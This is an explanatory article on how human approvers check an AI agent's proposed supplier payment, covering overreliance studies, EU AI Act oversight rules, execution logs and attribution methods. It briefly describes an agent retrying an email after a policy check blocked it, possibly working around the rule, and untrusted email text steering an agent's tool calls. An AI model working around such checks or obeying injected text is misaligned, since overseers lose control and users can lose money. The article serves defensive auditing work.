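The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. People became much more confident in results they should have rejected, although each confidence figure comes from only about 11 judgments and is therefore imprecise. They also took less time to find the errors they caught.

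The check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that this reasoning wrongly treated as met still received a green check. Participants also tended to verify what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In an earlier comparison of designs, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people found errors least often with a flowchart, the design that most emphasized the overall process.

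A ranking of sources could have the same effect as those check marks. An approver who sees the invoice record at the top of the list may conclude that the agent used the right document and skip comparing the account numbers. No experiment has tested this with attribution scores, but it would fit the pattern in the other experiments.

An approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether a decision needs a closer look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they detected varied widely. They tested and reviewed the agents' work, but they did not run the check that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the results they had. A firm that sends a payment for a second review only when the approver feels unsure would therefore miss many of the payments that need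 one.

Laboratory sessions are also short, while an approver may see prompts all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve repeatedly stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also cite evidence that people agree with an AI more often when they see its decision before forming their own. An interface could therefore ask the approver to enter the expected payee before it shows the agent's proposal and the scores. This would take more time, so it probably makes sense only for large or unusual payments.

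### What European law asks of overseers

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers must be able to interpret outputs and stay aware of overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues list other abilities the Act calls for, including being able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They object that such rules rarely consider whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

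The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Stand-alone systems are those used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside the list.

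Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, but it doesn't limit how many wrong outputs they may accept. A company that adds attribution scores to make outputs easier to interpret could make overreliance worse if people respond to the scores as they did to highlights and explanations. To find out, the company could include proposals it knows are wrong in its approvers' test cases and compare how many they catch with and without the scores.

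## Working through one approval with attribution and other records

Suppose the agent has proposed the payment in the invoice case, and the approver has time to check it properly. Separate studies have tested most parts of the seven-step procedure below, but nobody has tested the whole, so it may prove slower or less reliable than it looks. It takes little computation but a good deal of the approver's time, so it probably makes sense only for large or unusual payments. It also requires a record of what the agent did, in addition to attribution scores.

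### What an execution record contains

An execution record is a log of the tools an agent called, the arguments it passed, the values the tools returned and the files it built from other files. In the invoice case, the record would show that a lookup returned account 4471 and that the payment call contained the same number.

A record of where data traveled doesn't establish whether the model relied on it. Attribution can test whether the payment depended on the invoice record by removing that record, but the resulting score doesn't show who wrote the invoice or whether the ledger entry is an independent document.

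In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) measured how misleading a record can be when it is the only evidence. They built 400 agent scenarios, half of them designed so that untrusted text would reach or influence a sensitive tool call. One detector treated any logged path from an untrusted source to such a call as strong evidence of influence. It raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 of the 200 real cases, which is hardly better than guessing. Their own detector, NeuroTaint, also looks for text in the call that resembles the source. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases. In 40 scenarios, the untrusted text changed the agent's action without its content appearing in the call. NeuroTaint caught 37 of these, and the other detector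 caught 17. However, the judging model only predicts what the agent would do, so rerunning the agent is still the better test.

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues argue that logs cannot show whether a step depended on a source, however detailed they are. They recommend logging each step and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable. They also distinguish what the surrounding software logged from what the agent reported about itself. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defense that stores the origin of every tool argument and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Because the agent supplies these labels, the defense does not rely fully on them, and an approver should not either.

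A log can also omit the information needed to check whether an action followed a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a company requires prior approval for payments to new accounts but its log omits approvals, nobody can use the log to check compliance. Someone could also have altered the log. The paper ranks protection against this from none, through append-only logs and entries linked by cryptographic hashes, to digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In its test, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

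### Step 1: Write down the questions

For this payment there are three:

- Did the user authorize a payment to this payee?
- Where did the account number come from?
- Did outside text steer the action?

Only the user's request and the company's rules can settle whether the action was authorized. Attribution can help answer the other two questions, but one ranking can't answer both. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it canceled, while the customer's original message explains which reservation it chose.

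A scorer introduced in September 2026 takes the reviewer's question as an input, and in tests the question's wording affected how highly it ranked the correct source. The mean reciprocal rank of that source, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.515 when the question named the argument of interest and 0.228 when it asked about the action's arguments in general.

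A question is too vague if no answer to it could change the decision. "Which sources mattered?" is too vague, so a reviewer could instead ask whether the agent would have used this account number without the email.

### Step 2: Score the account number, not the whole call

The user's request dominated the scores for the whole payment call, so those scores are of little use for checking where the money is going. The approver should therefore score only the account number. The probabilities below are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier ones for the whole call.

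| Removed | Probability of the account number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | – |
| User's request | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Email | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Invoice record | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Ledger copy | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Both records | 0.05 | 2.99 |

The request now scores zero, as it should, because the user never mentioned an account number. The payee's name and the amount need separate scores.

If the probability stays near 0.99 after every removal, including the joint one, the agent has probably repeated the number in its notes or reasoning. The approver then has to remove those repetitions as well.

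### Step 3: Remove sources singly, then in groups

The last row of the table shows why the approver also has to remove the two bank records together. The approver can find such groups by searching the context for the account number, then remove every source that contains it. The email's sentences may have opposite effects, so the approver should remove them one at a time and score the decision to pay rather than the account number.

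Long agent histories contain too many possible groups. For these, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, first narrow the search to a few steps. They replay the history from the beginning, adding one step at a time, and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the final action a:

gain(step i) = log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i − 1)

The method scores each sentence within the steps that gain most by adding its scores on a necessity test and a sufficiency test, as SelfCite's reward does. In one example, a customer asks only for an update on a delayed parcel, but the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

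Qian and colleagues tested this on only eight constructed cases. The gain also depends on the order of events. If the agent read the invoice record before the ledger copy, the invoice record would get nearly all the credit for the account number, even if the agent later copied the number from the ledger. In tests by Liu and colleagues with three small models, ranking sources by gain put the correct one first for at most 26% of questions and in the top three for 42% to 57%. The gain is therefore more useful for choosing what to remove next than for identifying the source.

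A group removal has failed as a test if replacing the same amount of unrelated text lowers the probability just as much.

### Step 4: Run the model without the context

With both records removed, the model still gives the account number a probability of 0.05. A blind guess at a four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the model has some other source of information about it. The number may have been in the training data, or the remaining context may contain part of it.

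To find out, the approver removes all four sources and the agent's notes, keeping only the start of the payment call. If the probability stayed near 0.05, the model would already have some information about the account, and low scores for the records would be harder to interpret. Suppose it falls to 0.0001 instead, which means the request or the email had raised it. The approver then opens the email and finds a line that quotes the first digits of the account number.

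That is harmless if the digits match the supplier's real account. It also corrects the zero in the table, because the email does contain information about the number, although the two records had made that information redundant.

### Step 5: Repeat with a scorer of another kind

Removal scorers share many blind spots, so the repeat check should use a different kind of method. For an account number, a plain text search is the obvious choice. Other questions have no exact string to search for, and the approver may not have access to the agent's model.

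Liu and colleagues designed their scorer for that situation. It gives a small open model the agent's history and two options: the action the agent took, and an alternative that leaves the questioned part open, such as going ahead without committing to the account number. J measures how strongly the small model prefers the real action, averaged over two prompts that list the options in opposite order. Each token i in the history then gets the weight

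wᵢ = ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁ × e^(Rᵢ/τ)

The first factor is the size of the gradient at the token's embedding eᵢ. The similarity between that embedding and the question's is Rᵢ, and τ controls how much this similarity counts. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Scoring a whole history takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The complete system runs this on three small models. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts that step. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses from the steps in any model's top three.

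To test it, the researchers built A³Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about the actions of agents in simulated tasks. A language model proposed the correct source for each question, and people reviewed its choices. The table shows how often the system named that source on 1,041 held-out questions, and how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after reading the entire history.

| Question | Three small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
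|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is small, at 4.1 points, and the 95% intervals overlap. The lead shrinks to 2.5 points without the 17.6% of benchmark questions that reviewers had flagged because another source was plausible. The small models also ranked the correct sources higher on average than leave-one-out and ContextCite did, but those two scorers were not given the question.

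The system did worst at identifying where a value came from, which is the question this approver most needs to answer. In 73% of its errors on these questions, it picked a later mention of the value instead of the original. In one case, a customer asked an agent to find a new address in old orders. The ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12, but the system named step 17, where the agent used it to update an order. A text search would have found step 12. Letting the fourth model choose every time, from the top fives instead of the top threes, raised accuracy on these questions to 51.5%, still well below Sonnet's.

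When all three small models ranked the same step first, they were right 77% of the time, which is only moderately reassuring. Liu and colleagues state that the results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what caused the acting model's decision.

In the invoice case, the approver should use text search for the account number and might use query-conditioned attribution to look for the company rule that allowed payment before delivery. If either method points to a source that appeared irrelevant in the removal tests, step 3 most likely missed a copy.

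### Step 6: Compare the scores with the execution record

The record shows some facts that removing parts of the context cannot reveal. The approver should look up which tool result first contained the account number and whether the ledger copy came from the invoice record. If accounting software created the ledger entry from the invoice, the two matching numbers are one piece of evidence, because a forged invoice would have corrupted both. The approver then needs a source outside the agent's context, such as last year's payments to the same supplier.

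An agent's failed attempts are also relevant to the approval. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that retried an email with different content after a policy check blocked the first version. An approver who sees only the final version can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule.

The worst sign at this step is an account number that does not appear in any logged request or tool result. Either the log is incomplete or the agent made the number up.

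*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that turns long, hard-to-read records into graphs. Software first copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into pieces of evidence and phases of work, and adds labeled links between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final answer and follow the links back to the original records.

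In one of two case studies, an agent analyzed air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph connected that failure to the repair, the successful rerun, the resulting tables and plot, and the final claim. In the other case study, an agent added a function to a code library. The graph separated the tests of the original design from a later test of an error the agent had not handled at first.

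Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors with the graphs. They also warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, since a model infers them. A "supports" link between the invoice and the payment would be one model's inference about another's work, so the approver should still open the invoice.

An audit of *ProReviewer* (2026), a system that writes peer reviews of scientific papers and logs its evidence, suggests that such chains can break between the log and the source. Two people checked 120 of its review points. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the log entries those points cited were faithful to the paper under review. Common errors included reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. An approver who compares the payment only with the agent's notes would miss this kind of mistake.

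### Step 7: Decide, and record what the scores could not show

Suppose the checks turn out well. The user asked for this supplier's March invoice to be paid, the amount matches, and the account is the one the company paid last year. Removing the email's sentence about incomplete deliveries makes the payment more likely, so the agent gave that warning some weight but proposed the payment anyway. The approver can't tell from this run's scores or logs whether the goods arrived, so they should find out another way. If the goods did arrive, the payment can go ahead.

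The approver should then write down what is still unknown. Here, the removals could not show which of the two bank records the agent read, and nobody tested whether the email affected the timing of the payment. If the payment later proves wrong, an investigator will know which questions are open and won't mistake a low score for a finding that the email was harmless. The note should also include the model version and the exact context in case the removals need to be rerun.

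If the account number had differed from last year's, the approver should have refused the payment until the supplier confirmed the change through a known phone number. High attribution scores for the two records would not have justified approving it, since an agent can rely heavily on a forged invoice.

### Claims and the tests they need

"Attribution" in this table means scores from removals, including joint ones.

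| Claim | Test | Is attribution enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Without these records, the agent would probably not have used this account number. | Remove them together, along with any repetitions, and compare with removing unrelated text. | Yes, for this model and context |
| The agent copied the number from the invoice and not from the ledger. | Check the log for which one it had opened before the call. | No, and if it had opened both, the log isn't enough either |
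| The email had no effect on the payment. | Remove the email whole and sentence by sentence, then rerun the agent several times. | Only in part, because small effects and effects on earlier steps can escape the test |
| The invoice supports the payment details. | Read the invoice and compare. | No |
| The bank details are correct. | Compare them with a record from outside the context. | No |
| The user authorized the payment. | Compare the payee, amount and conditions with the request and the company's rules. | No |
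| The email hijacked the agent. | Show that the email changed the action and that the user had not authorized the change. | Only for the change in the action |
| The supplier is responsible for a wrong payment. | Establish what caused it and what each party could have foreseen. | No |

The test for responsibility follows *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They define a party's causal contribution as how much the probability of the harm falls when that party's decisions are removed, much like a leave-one-out score. But they assign responsibility only for harm that a reasonably informed party in the same role should have anticipated. A supplier whose honest email happened to trigger an early payment would have a high causal contribution and perhaps no responsibility.
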